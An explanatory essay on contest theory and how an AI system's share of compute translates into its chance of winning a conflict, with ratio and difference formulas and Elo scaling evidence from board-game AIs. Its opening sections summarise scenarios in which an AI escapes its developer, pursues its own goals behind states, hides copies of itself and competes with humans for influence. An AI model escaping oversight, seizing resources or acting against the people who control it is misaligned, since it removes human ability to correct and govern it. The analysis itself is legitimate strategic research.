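# How a share of resources translates into winning a conflict among AI systems

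## What does it mean to win a conflict with a given share of resources?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies how the resources rivals spend against one another affect each rival's chance of winning. It is usually applied to lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, sport and war. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, whose main resource is compute, the computing power used to train or run them.

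The chance that an AI system wins a conflict depends on how conflict works as well as on its share of resources. Suppose two systems come into conflict, one with 60 percent of their combined compute and the other with 40 percent. A natural assumption is that each system's chance of winning equals its share, so the larger one has a 60 percent chance. With a 90 to 10 split, it would have a 90 percent chance. That assumption may be right, but under others a system with 60 percent of the compute wins almost every time, or one with only 10 percent still wins one time in four.

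### The parties and the conflict

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, defines a contest as a game in which each player exerts effort to raise its probability of winning a prize. Players do not get the effort back, whether they win or lose.

The players in a conflict among AI systems could be the systems themselves, firms and states that act through them, or all of these at once. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, illustrates how complicated this can get. An AI called Agent-4 escapes the company that built it and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. Agent-4 and a Chinese system, Deep-2, pursue their own ends behind the states that host them. They face Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States, which has far more compute. The conflict includes hacking,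 propaganda and an Iranian drone attack on a data centre, and it ends when the three AI systems agree to divide up outer space.

Other writers describe narrower conflicts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a balance between states in which rivals sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models one AI trying to disable another before the other can defend itself, and names cyber warfare as one of the main forms such a fight may take. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND by Sytsma (2026), models two economic blocs that compete without needing to use force. The leader stands to gain a lead in income that the follower can no longer close.

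KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that copies of one AI may work for many different controllers. The copies could together outperform the rest of humanity without forming one side in a conflict. So if a single model runs on 60 percent of the world's compute, it does not follow that any one party has 60 percent.

### Resources held, resources committed and capability

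The compute that a party holds is only an upper limit on what it can commit to a conflict, and only the compute it commits counts. A chip's owner may have rented it to someone else, so *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, separates who owns compute from who uses it. A party may also need most of its compute to serve customers, do research or run an economy.

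The share of resources a side commits to a conflict can differ greatly from the share it holds. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) imagines an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with the other 99. If the AI uses everything it has to gain influence over the long-run future and the humans use a tenth of what they have, he would not be surprised to see the AI end up with about 10 percent of the influence. The AI would be committing 1 unit against the humans' 9.9. In the 60–40 case, a larger side that commits half of its compute puts 30 units against 40 and becomes the smaller side. In the 90–10 case, it would have to hold back eight ninths of its compute before the two were level.

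Splitting resources among several actors has a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts American compute at five times China's, but predicts that the leading American project will have only one and a half to two times the compute of a centralised Chinese one, because many companies share the American total.

Capability is what the committed compute can do. Jia and colleagues make the same distinction for older kinds of conflict, such as war, where the outcome depends on military capacity on the battlefield. Each side produces that capacity from labour and arms, and one side may be better at producing it than the other. Equal amounts of compute can likewise yield different capability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity, roughly the amount of work that the available chips can support when they run AI agents, grew by a factor of 4.6 in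 a year, while compute grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A side that missed those gains would be weaker than its share of compute suggests.

Compute can also be used either to train a system or to run it, which is called inference. As a rough rule, more training gives a party a better system, while more inference lets it run more copies or lets each copy work longer on a problem. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that the two amounts should be roughly equal, because a developer can to some extent substitute one for the other. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. It also found that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the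 rest going to experiments and other work.

Two parties with equal compute on the day a conflict starts may be unevenly matched, since one of them may have trained a much better system beforehand. Sytsma separately tracks the quality of each bloc's AI, how widely the bloc uses it, and the hardware available to run it. A thousand copies of a mediocre system may beat ten copies of an excellent one at searching many computers for known weaknesses, because that job divides easily. But extra copies may add very little if the job is to find a weakness that the mediocre system cannot recognise.

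### Share, gap and ratio

Share, gap and ratio are three simple ways to compare what two parties have. A party's share is its amount divided by the total, the gap is the larger amount minus the smaller, and the ratio is the larger amount divided by the smaller. If one side has 60 units and the other has 40, the larger side's share is 60 percent, the gap is 20 units and the ratio is 1.5. If both sides grow tenfold, the share and the ratio stay the same, but the gap grows to 200 units.

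Between two parties, a share of *s* is equivalent to a ratio of *s* / (1 − *s*), so 60 percent means 1.5 to 1, and 90 percent means 9 to 1. A move from 90 to 99 percent looks modest as a change of share, but it raises the ratio from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1.

With three or more parties, this equivalence no longer holds. A party with 60 percent of the resources may face one rival with 40 percent or two rivals with 20 percent each. In the second case, it has three times as much as either opponent, but the ratio falls to 1.5 if they combine. The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 in the AI Futures Project scenario follows this logic, since each alone would probably end up powerless against the United States.

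### From resources to outcomes

A contest success function is a formula that turns each party's committed resources into its probability of winning. A party's probability goes up when it commits more and goes down when its rival does. In the simplest versions one party always wins, though Jia and colleagues describe versions that allow a draw.

The function can be deterministic. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use one that returns only success or failure. The AI that starts first disables its rival if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's delay in starting plus the rival's time to prepare a defence. Compute matters in their model only because it affects these times. Probabilities are needed because nobody knows the times in advance.

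Economists also read the output as the fraction of the prize that each party receives. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) adopts this reading and gives the example of market competition, where rivals can divide what they are competing for. If the output is 0.6, the larger side gets the whole prize 60 percent of the time on the first reading, and 60 percent of the prize every time on the second. The averages are equal, but a party that would not survive a defeat has good reason to prefer dividing the prize. The second reading does not fit prizes that cannot be divided, such as sole control over a weapons system.

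Games give the cleanest measurements of who beats whom, and a useful scale for comparing players. Playing strength, also called Bradley-Terry strength, is a number given to each player such that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A draw counts as half a win. The Elo rating, used in chess, is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses a rating equal to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and tenfold odds, or a win rate of about 91 percent. If strength were proportional to compute, a 60–40 split would give the larger side a lead of about 70 Elo points, and a 90–10 split a lead of about 380.

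The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a fixed gap in Elo points is a fixed ratio of strengths. The claim that the gap in compute decides a conflict means little unless we know whether that gap is measured in units of compute or in its logarithm.

A contest success function takes the committed resources as given, but in a real conflict each party chooses how much to commit and tries to anticipate the other. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In an invented example, the 90–10 pair fight over a prize worth 20 units of compute to each of them. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total committed, and each keeps whatever it does not commit. In equilibrium, both commit 5 units. If either committed 6 instead, its chance would rise from 50 to about 55 percent, which would add about 0.9 units to its expected winnings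 but use up one more unit. Each side therefore wins half the time, although one has nine times as much as the other. The larger side's extra resources begin to matter when the prize is so valuable, as survival would be, that the smaller side commits everything it has and would commit more if it could.

Winning a contest takes much less than the dominance that writers on AI often discuss. Bostrom's term for that dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority great enough to let one party achieve "complete world domination". This requires superiority over everyone else, not just one opponent. The superiority needed also depends on the time and place. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In KatjaGrace's summary, a project gains such an advantage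 when its capability is far enough ahead of every other project's. A small party could in principle do this, but it would have to be productive enough to make up for its size. In a passage he contributed to the same guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

### Three candidate answers

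One answer is that a side wins in proportion to its share of resources. A side with 60 percent of the compute wins 60 percent of the time, or gets 60 percent of the prize. The best-known argument of this kind, from paulfchristiano, is about influence. If humans hold 99 percent of resources and an AI holds 1 percent, humans could divide into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, symmetry suggests that each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99 percent. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, and he does not think it is strictly true.

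In the gap answer, a side's chance of winning depends on how many more units it has than its opponent. A side with 600 units against 400 is therefore far safer than one with 60 against 40, and a lead becomes more secure as both sides grow in proportion. It also follows that having 20 units against none is no better than having 1,020 against 1,000. This is hard to believe of most wars, but less strange where a side that has committed nothing can still win by luck.

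Finally, the outcome may depend on the ratio of capabilities, with compute mattering only because it increases capability. The effect of a lead in compute then depends on how fast capability grows with compute. If returns diminish, a lead in compute produces a proportionally smaller lead in capability, but if they increase, even a modest lead in compute can be close to decisive.

The table gives the larger side's chance of winning under each answer. The gap column assumes that a gap of 20 units gives a 60 percent chance and that every further 20 units multiply the odds by the same factor. The two capability columns use the playing-strength rule. Capability grows as the square root of compute in one and as the square of compute in the other. All the figures are illustrative.

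| Compute | Share | Gap | Capability ratio, square root | Capability ratio, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 60% | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 90 against 10 | 90% | 84% | 75% | 99% |
| 600 against 400 | 60% | 98% | 55% | 69% |

If capability were exactly proportional to compute, the capability ratio would give the same figures as the share, so for two parties the share answer is a special case of the ratio answer. Telling the two apart requires comparing lopsided contests with close ones to see how steeply the win rate climbs with the larger side's share. The gap answer is easier to test, at least in principle, by growing both sides tenfold, keeping the split at 60 to 40, and checking whether the larger side wins more often than before.

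## Does the chance of winning depend on the ratio of resources or on the gap?

Economists mostly use two formulas to calculate a side's chance of winning from the resources each side commits. The ratio form depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, while the difference form depends only on the gap between them. Each formula follows from a few assumptions about how conflict works, and those assumptions are easier to judge than the formulas.

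### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in 1980 as a lottery. Each side buys as many tickets as it likes and one ticket wins the prize, so a side that holds 60 of 100 tickets has a 60 percent chance of winning. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) quotes Tullock's view that the model resembled a court trial and "any other two-party conflict".

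The general version starts from the odds. Suppose one side commits x units and its opponent commits y. The odds in favour of the side with x units are the ratio x/y raised to a power r. Turning those odds into a probability gives

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r is the decisiveness parameter. At r = 1, the formula is Tullock's lottery. If a side doubles its resources, its odds quadruple at r = 2 but rise only about 1.4-fold at r = 0.5. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning.

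| Decisiveness parameter | 60 against 40 | 90 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| r close to 0 | about 50% | about 50% |
| r = 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| r = 1 | 60% | 90% |
| r = 2 | 69% | 98.8% |
| r = 5 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| r extremely large | about 100% | about 100% |

When the sides have unequal resources, the chance of winning equals the share of resources only at r = 1. Anyone who infers a 60 percent chance of winning from 60 percent of the compute is therefore assuming that r = 1. The assumption matters most for a very weak side. A side with 10 percent of the resources wins one time in four at r = 0.5, one time in 82 at r = 2, and about one time in 59,000 at r = 5.

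The top and bottom rows show the limits. Any ratio raised to the power of zero is 1, so as r approaches 0 the odds become even, whatever the two sides commit. As r grows without limit, any lead becomes decisive. At r = 100, a side with 51 units against 49 wins 98 percent of the time. In the limit, the contest is an all-pay auction, in which the side that commits the most is certain to win and every side loses what it committed.

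A side's playing strength is x^r, so r also determines the Elo lead that a given ratio of resources provides. For a 60–40 split, raising r from 1 to 2 doubles the lead to about 141 points.

With more than two sides, each side's x^r is divided by the sum for all of them, and r then determines whether weaker parties lose by being separate. Take a party with 60 units that faces two rivals with 20 each. At r = 1 it wins 60 percent of the time whether or not the rivals pool their resources. At r = 2 it wins 82 percent of the time against separate rivals and 69 percent against a combined one. At r = 0.5 the effect reverses: the large party wins only 46 percent of the time against separate rivals, compared with 55 percent if they combine. (Here the rivals' two chances of winning count together, although only one of them gets the prize.)

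### The difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that economists had neglected an equally interesting alternative. In his difference form, each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor. The odds are exp(k(x − y)), which gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x))).

The constant k sets how much each unit of lead improves the odds of winning. At k = 0.02, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, each unit improves them by about 2 percent. A lead of 20 units gives a 60 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 98 percent.

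One of Hirshleifer's two main objections to the ratio form as a description of fighting was that a side committing nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits any amount. But countries sometimes surrender without a fight, and they may reasonably expect to keep something, because the victor has to spend resources to find and extract the spoils. In the difference form with k = 0.02, a side that commits nothing against 100 units keeps 12 percent of the prize, or has a 12 percent chance of winning it.

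Hirshleifer's other complaint is about when an extra unit helps most. He thought that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. The difference form fits this view because its curve is steepest where the two sides are equal. In the ratio form, the steepest point always comes earlier. If r is 1 or less, each extra unit adds less than the one before. If r is greater than 1, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the side's chance of winning reaches (r − 1)/(2r), and less after that. Against an opponent with 100 units, this turning point comes at 58 units when r = 2 and at 92 units when r = 5. The complaint therefore matters when r is low, but matters little when r is high and the conflict is highly decisive.

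He also objected that when the parties choose how much to commit, the ratio form rules out both peace and one-sided surrender.

Hirshleifer thought the right form depends on the conditions of the conflict. He expected the ratio form to apply on an open, uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay fully effective. He expected the difference form to apply where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He did not test these expectations. Some conflicts among AI systems would be closer to his second description. An AI has a refuge if it has hidden copies of itself on computers its opponent does not know about, and each side may not know how many resources the other has.

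But refuges are a better argument for giving the loser some minimum chance than for making everything depend on the gap. A simpler repair is to give each side a headstart, a fixed number of lottery tickets that it holds before committing anything. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) shows which assumptions lead to this rule. The main one is about how much each party's effort reduces the other's chance of winning, compared with making no effort. If the ratio between the two parties' reductions stays the same when all efforts grow in proportion, then, given some standard conditions, each side's score is b + a·x^r, where b is the headstart.

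Suppose r = 1 and each side has a headstart of 10 tickets. A side that commits nothing against 100 units still has an 8 percent chance of winning. With 60 units against 40, the larger side wins 58.3 percent of the time, and with 600 against 400 it wins 59.8 percent. Increasing both sides' resources in proportion therefore helps the larger side a little, as in the difference form, but at this 3-to-2 ratio its chance never rises above 60 percent.

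In both the ratio and difference forms, when the leading side adds resources, an extra unit becomes less useful to the side that is behind. In the ratio form at r = 1, one more unit raises the smaller side's chance by about 0.6 percentage points when it has 40 units against 60, but by about 0.53 points when it has 40 against 90. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression, and they question it because the effect can go the other way in a research race. If the leader's discoveries leak through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs, more research by the leader makes the follower's own research more productive. Neither formula can represent an AI developer whose compute becomes more useful as it copies a leading rival's methods.

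### The assumptions behind the two forms

*Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from axioms, which are general properties that a contest might reasonably have. A party's chance of winning should go up with its own resources and down with its rivals'. If two parties swap resources, they should swap chances. Most importantly, the outcome between two parties should not depend on what a third party has. Together these axioms mean that each party has a score that depends only on its own resources, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all scores.

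The odds between two parties are then the ratio of their scores, and odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 2 to 1 favourite against C, then A is a 6 to 1 favourite against C. Either form follows from one further assumption.

The ratio form assumes that multiplying everyone's resources by the same number changes nobody's chance. Suppose A has 4 units, B has 2 and C has 1. A has twice as much as B, and B has twice as much as C, so A is favoured over B at the same odds as B is over C, say q to 1. A's odds against C are then q × q to 1. Squaring the ratio of resources therefore squares the odds, and by the same argument, multiplying any two ratios multiplies their odds. The only steadily increasing function with this property is a power of the ratio, (x/y)^r.

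The difference form instead assumes that adding the same amount to everyone's resources changes nobody's chance of winning. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 20 and C has none. If a gap of 20 gives odds of q to 1, A has those odds against B and B has them against C, so A's odds against C, with a gap of 40, must be q × q to 1. Odds therefore multiply when gaps add, and only an exponential function of the gap, exp(k(x − y)), has this property.

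Yu notes that these proofs, by Skaperdas and later by Clark and Riis, work only with three or more contestants, and that Blavatskyy found counterexamples with two. In a conflict between just two AI systems, one could therefore accept that only the ratio of their compute counts and still reject the ratio form. For instance, the chance of winning might follow the cumulative normal distribution, applied to the logarithm of the ratio. If we set both curves to give 60 percent at a 60–40 split, they also nearly agree at 90–10, where the ratio form gives the stronger side 90 percent and the normal curve gives it 91.5. At 99 to 1, however, the ratio form gives the weaker side a 1 percent chance, about five times the 0.2 percent that the normal curve gives. Data from fairly even contests would hardly distinguish the two.

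The assumption about third parties can also fail. A system that is busy defending itself against one opponent may lose to another that it would normally beat.

In 1998 Clark and Riis dropped the requirement that parties who swap efforts must also swap chances of winning. Each side's x^r can then have its own weight, so equal resources need not mean equal chances. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, give the example of a defender, who usually but not always has an advantage. In a 90–10 conflict, the smaller side would need a weight nine times its opponent's to have an even chance of winning at r = 1, and 81 times at r = 2. Either weight is equivalent to making each of its units nine times as effective.

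### Where the chance comes from

The axioms do not explain why the side with more resources sometimes loses. Another way to derive the formulas is to suppose that each side's performance depends on its resources and on luck, and that the better performance wins.

If luck multiplies resources, a side with 40 units beats a side with 60 whenever its luck is more than one and a half times as good. The same is true with 400 units against 600, so its chance of winning is unchanged. If luck is added to resources, the smaller side has to be luckier by more than 20 units in the first case and more than 200 in the second. The chance of winning therefore depends on the ratio of resources when luck multiplies them, as in the ratio form, and on the gap when luck is added, as in the difference form.

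The exact formulas require luck to follow particular distributions. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974, in work on how people choose between alternatives, that luck added to resources gives the logistic curve of the difference form if it follows the extreme value distribution. Normally distributed luck gives a similar curve called the probit. Jia (2008) showed in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* that luck multiplying resources gives the ratio form if it follows the inverse exponential distribution, which has a long tail of very lucky performances. In his derivation, r describes the luck, and a lower r makes extreme performances more common, so resources count for less.

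A conflict between AI systems could involve both kinds of luck. If one developer happens to find a training method that makes all its compute more productive, the benefit grows with how much compute it has. If an intruder finds a password that someone left in a public file, the benefit may be the same for a large system as for a small one.

A third case falls between these two. Suppose each unit of compute has its own independent luck, and a side's performance is the total across its units. When both sides grow tenfold, the gap between them also grows tenfold, but the luck in the total grows only by the square root of ten, about 3.2 times, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the luck is roughly normally distributed and the larger side wins 60 percent of the time with 60 units against 40, it wins about 79 percent of the time with 600 against 400. The ratio form would give 60 percent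 and the difference form 98 percent.

The result is different if only a side's best attempt counts. Suppose two AI systems are looking for a serious flaw in the same software, each unit of compute allows one attempt, and the side with the best find wins. One side makes 60 attempts and the other makes 40. Kirkegaard (2020), in *Microfounded Contest Design*, explains the outcome using Fullerton and McAfee's model of research tournaments. Each of the 100 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side that makes 60 of them wins 60 percent of the time. This is the ratio form with r = 1. It holds whether good finds are common or extremely rare, because the argument does not depend on how the quality of attempts is distributed.

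Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, argue that the same principle explains why the ratio form fits many kinds of competition. Architects submit their best design, and lawyers present their strongest evidence. A race to be first also works this way, because a side's finishing time depends on its earliest success. If breakthroughs arrive at random, and one side averages six a year and the other four, the faster side makes the next breakthrough 60 percent of the time. Fu and Lu also prove that with three or more contestants, only one distribution of luck, when luck acts as a multiplier, gives the ratio form. With two contestants, other distributions can also give it.

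They give a counterexample in which the contestants' worst performances matter, and compare it to top-level board games, where people often blame a loss on the single most harmful move. In this example, each contestant's chance of winning still equals its share of the effort when there are two contestants, but not when there are three.

The best-attempt argument is the most concrete reason to expect an AI system's chance of winning to equal its share of compute, but it holds only if the attempts are independent and equally good. If one side's attempts are generally better, Kirkegaard notes, its share of the attempts is only a lower bound on its chance of winning. For example, if each attempt by the smaller side in a 90–10 conflict is as good as the best of three by its opponent, the smaller side in effect makes 30 attempts against 90 and wins a quarter of the time. A system may also repeat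 itself, and if a hundred times as much compute produces only ten times as many distinct attempts, r falls to 0.5. But r can rise above 1 if extra compute makes each attempt better as well as allowing more of them. Experiments with game-playing AI give some estimates of which effect is larger.

Some conflicts, such as lawsuits and propaganda campaigns, are decided by an audience. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which a judge starts with a belief about who is right and revises it based on the evidence each side produces. The judge's final odds are the initial odds multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. If that factor is the ratio of the two sides' evidence raised to a power r, the result is a ratio form weighted by the judge's initial belief. At r = 1, a side with nine times as much evidence could still lose if the judge initially thought its case less than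 one ninth as likely as its opponent's.

### Draws

Cyberattacks and wars can end without a winner. Jia's *Contests with the Probability of a Draw* allows for this outcome when the two sides' performances are too close for either to force a win. Jia and colleagues report two formulas that follow from this approach, which give different results as resources grow.

In one formula, each side's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of its score and an enlarged version of its opponent's. If the opponent's score is multiplied by 1.5 and r = 1, a 60–40 split gives the larger side a 50 percent chance of winning and the smaller side 31 percent, with a 19 percent chance of a draw. These figures stay the same if both sides grow tenfold. The other formula divides each side's score by the sum of both scores plus a constant, as though a third contestant with fixed resources were taking part.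 Jia and Skaperdas suggest thinking of this contestant as Nature, which wins when there is a draw. If Nature has 20 units, a 60–40 conflict ends in a draw 17 percent of the time, but a 600–400 conflict does so only 2 percent of the time. Under this formula, draws would become rare as AI systems grow, even between well-matched opponents.

Yu shows that a contest with headstarts is equivalent to one that may end in a draw, in which case a lottery with fixed odds decides who gets the prize.

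### Between ratio and gap

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, asks what a result in a small fight implies about larger ones. If two fighters have a given chance of beating one, the difference form gives 1,001 fighters the same chance against 1,000, while the ratio form gives that chance to 2,000 fighters against 1,000. Hwang finds neither implication obvious. One more fighter probably matters less in a large army than in a small one, but a two-to-one advantage may be worth more when the armies are large.

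He therefore constructs a family of functions that contains both forms. Its odds are

exp(κ(x^(1−ρ) − y^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)),

where κ (kappa) sets how much resources count and ρ (rho) sets the position between the two forms. At ρ = 0 this is the difference form, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes the ratio form. The table shows what the family gives for Hwang's example if two fighters beat one two thirds of the time.

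| Value of ρ | 2 against 1 | 1,001 against 1,000 | 2,000 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (difference form) | 67% | 67% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 50.05% | 80% |
| 1 (ratio form) | 67% | 50.02% | 67% |

The number ρ determines how much the larger side must add to keep its chance of winning the same when the smaller side adds one unit. That amount is the ratio of the larger side's resources to the smaller side's, raised to the power ρ. In a 90–10 conflict, it is one unit in the difference form, three units at ρ = 0.5, and nine units in the ratio form. A dominant AI developer could easily match a small rival's growth in the difference form, but in the ratio form it would have to build nine data centres for every one that the rival built.

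*New contest success functions* (2014) takes a similar approach through the axioms, deriving the whole family of functions that satisfy a weighted mixture of Skaperdas's two conditions. Both of Skaperdas's forms are special cases. Hwang also fitted his family of functions to records of battles, and the estimates were close to the ratio form.

### The units of measurement

Whether the two forms differ depends partly on how resources are measured. If the difference form is applied to the logarithm of compute, the odds are exp(k(ln x − ln y)), which equals (x/y)^k. This is the ratio form applied to compute itself, with r equal to k. Saying that the outcome depends on the gap in orders of magnitude is therefore the same as saying that it depends on the ratio of compute.

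Elo ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength, are a familiar example. Hirshleifer's complaint about where returns peak also depends on the scale used for resources. If we plot the ratio form against the logarithm of resources, its curve is steepest where the two sides are equal, as he wanted.

Hwang concludes that we often do not know the right unit for fighting effort, so choosing a contest success function partly means choosing how to transform the quantity we can observe. Some transformations change r without changing the function's form. For example, if capability grows as the square root of compute, a conflict with r = 2 in capability has r = 1 in compute.

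The two forms still conflict if both are meant to apply to untransformed compute. In the ratio form, r is the same whether we count chips or thousands of chips. In the difference form, k applies to one particular unit, and a value that fits today's conflicts strongly affects the predictions for later ones. Suppose a 60–40 split gives the larger side a 60 percent chance of winning now, and both sides' compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for total compute. With k unchanged, the larger side's chance rises to 74 percent after one year and 94 percent after two, although its share is still 60 percent. This could happen if the weaker side's chance depends on something that does not grow with compute, such as a fixed number of hiding places or a fixed amount of luck. If luck grows in proportion to the systems, the weaker side's chance stays at 40 percent.

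## How far does extra compute raise an AI system's chance of beating another?

Most of the evidence comes from AI systems that play games. Researchers train many versions of a system with different amounts of compute, play them against one another, and calculate each version's Elo rating. The rise in rating for each tenfold increase in compute gives the decisiveness parameter r. Estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.25. At those values, the side with more compute wins 54 to 62 percent of the time when compute is split 60–40, and 69 to 94 percent of the time when it is split 90–10.

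### Converting Elo ratings into r

Suppose a system's Elo rating rises by c points every time its compute grows tenfold. Since 400 points mean ten times the playing strength, each tenfold increase multiplies its strength by 10^(c/400), so its strength is proportional to its compute raised to the power c/400. A system with x units of compute has odds of (x/y)^(c/400) against a system with y units. This is the ratio form, with

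r = c / 400.

If tenfold compute adds 400 points, r is 1 and the odds are 10 to 1. If it adds 200 points, r is 0.5 and the odds are about 3 to 1. Doubling compute adds about 30% as many points as a tenfold increase, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3.

A straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore always means a power law in playing strength, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. Neumann and Gros, who derived this, think some power laws went unnoticed because researchers plotted them in Elo.

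The same chart can help decide between the ratio form and the difference form. In the difference form, only the gap in compute matters, so ratings rise in proportion to compute. Going from 10 units to 100 adds ten times as many points as going from 1 unit to 10. In the ratio form, both steps add the same number of points.

### Hex

Jones (2021) made the first careful measurement of how extra compute affects an AI system's chance of beating another, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game entirely by playing against itself, to play Hex. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns from the improved choices. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex suited the experiment because a larger board makes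 the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had every two snapshots for the same board size play each other 1,024 times, swapping colours for half the games. Then, for each amount of training compute, he took the highest rating any snapshot achieved.

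On every board, the best rating stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. While the rating was rising, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so r = 1.25. A system with twice its opponent's compute would win about 70 percent of the time, and one with ten times as much about 95 percent. The results fit the ratio form much better than the difference form, because each tenfold increase in that range added roughly the same number of points.

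Jones's summary was that twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. Those odds of 2 to 1 would mean r = 1, or only 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. He noted, crediting Paul Christiano, that the best-attempt argument also predicts two thirds if each unit of compute provides one attempt. This suggested to him that a Hex player might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, although he said the match could be a coincidence.

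The measured slope is somewhat steeper than that argument implies. Neumann and Gros recalculated r from Jones's data and got about 1.3. This makes little difference when one side has twice the compute, raising its chance of winning from 67 to 70 percent. If compute is split 90–10, however, the weaker side wins one game in ten at r = 1 and about one in 17 at r = 1.25. Extra compute in Hex apparently did a little more than provide extra attempts of the same quality.

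A lead in compute helped only within a limited range, which widened as the game got harder. Players below that range move more or less at random. Once both players are above it, they play perfectly, so even a hundredfold lead gives no advantage. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed to improve on random play by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The ratio between those two amounts grew about 29-fold from the smallest board to the largest.

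Jones also measured how far inference compute can replace training compute. He varied how many positions a trained model searched before each move, from one to 512. On the 9×9 board, a model with ten times as much training compute played equally well with about one fifteenth of the inference compute. Together with the 500-point slope, this implies that ten times as much inference compute adds roughly 425 points, or r of about 1.06. That figure is approximate because each model gained less and less as its search grew.

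A party may be unable to train a new system after a conflict begins, but it could make up for having less training compute by using more compute on each decision. With a tenth of its rival's training compute, it would need about 15 times as much compute per decision to match its rival. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute were so easy to substitute. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

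### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with two other board games and found that compute made much less difference. Players try to line up four tokens in Connect Four, dropping them into an upright grid, and five in Pentago, on a board whose quarters rotate. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes, each six times with different random seeds, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

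In both games r was 0.55, even though a Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves and a Pentago player can have 288. At that value, a system with twice its opponent's compute would win 59 percent of the time, and one with ten times as much would win 78 percent. Neumann and Gros based these figures on the best agents at each level of compute, but r was almost the same when they averaged over the six training runs. A developer that can afford only one run should therefore expect a similar return.

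The researchers also tested Oware, a seed-capturing game, and found that r was only 0.37. That estimate is less reliable because the largest networks failed to train properly. They also inferred an exponent of about 0.5 from another team's ratings of simulated humanoid footballers, but it applies to the amount of training data, not compute.

Under the best-attempt model, ten times the compute was equivalent to about 18 times as many independent attempts in Hex, 3.5 times as many in Connect Four and Pentago, and 2.3 times as many in Oware.

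Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex came out so much higher. The type of game may matter, or the design of the networks, since Jones increased both their depth and their width, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their default values. They point out that researchers had to correct the scaling exponents of language models after tuning one such setting, and the same could happen here. Draws may be another reason, because they pull the result towards 50 percent and are possible in Connect Four but not in Hex.

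If r depends on training settings as well as on the rules of the game, then it partly measures how well developers use extra compute. It could rise as their methods improve, even if the other conditions of the conflict stay the same.

Neumann and Gros also tested fully trained Connect Four agents, giving each one the same inference compute per move. Larger networks needed more compute per position, so they could evaluate fewer positions. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the trend broke down for large networks, at a size that depended on the amount of inference compute. A party that uses a lot of compute to train a large system may gain little from it if it doesn't also have enough compute to run it.

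### When larger models play worse

A larger model can also be weaker. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on Checkers and Oware and found that ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so there was still room to improve at that game.

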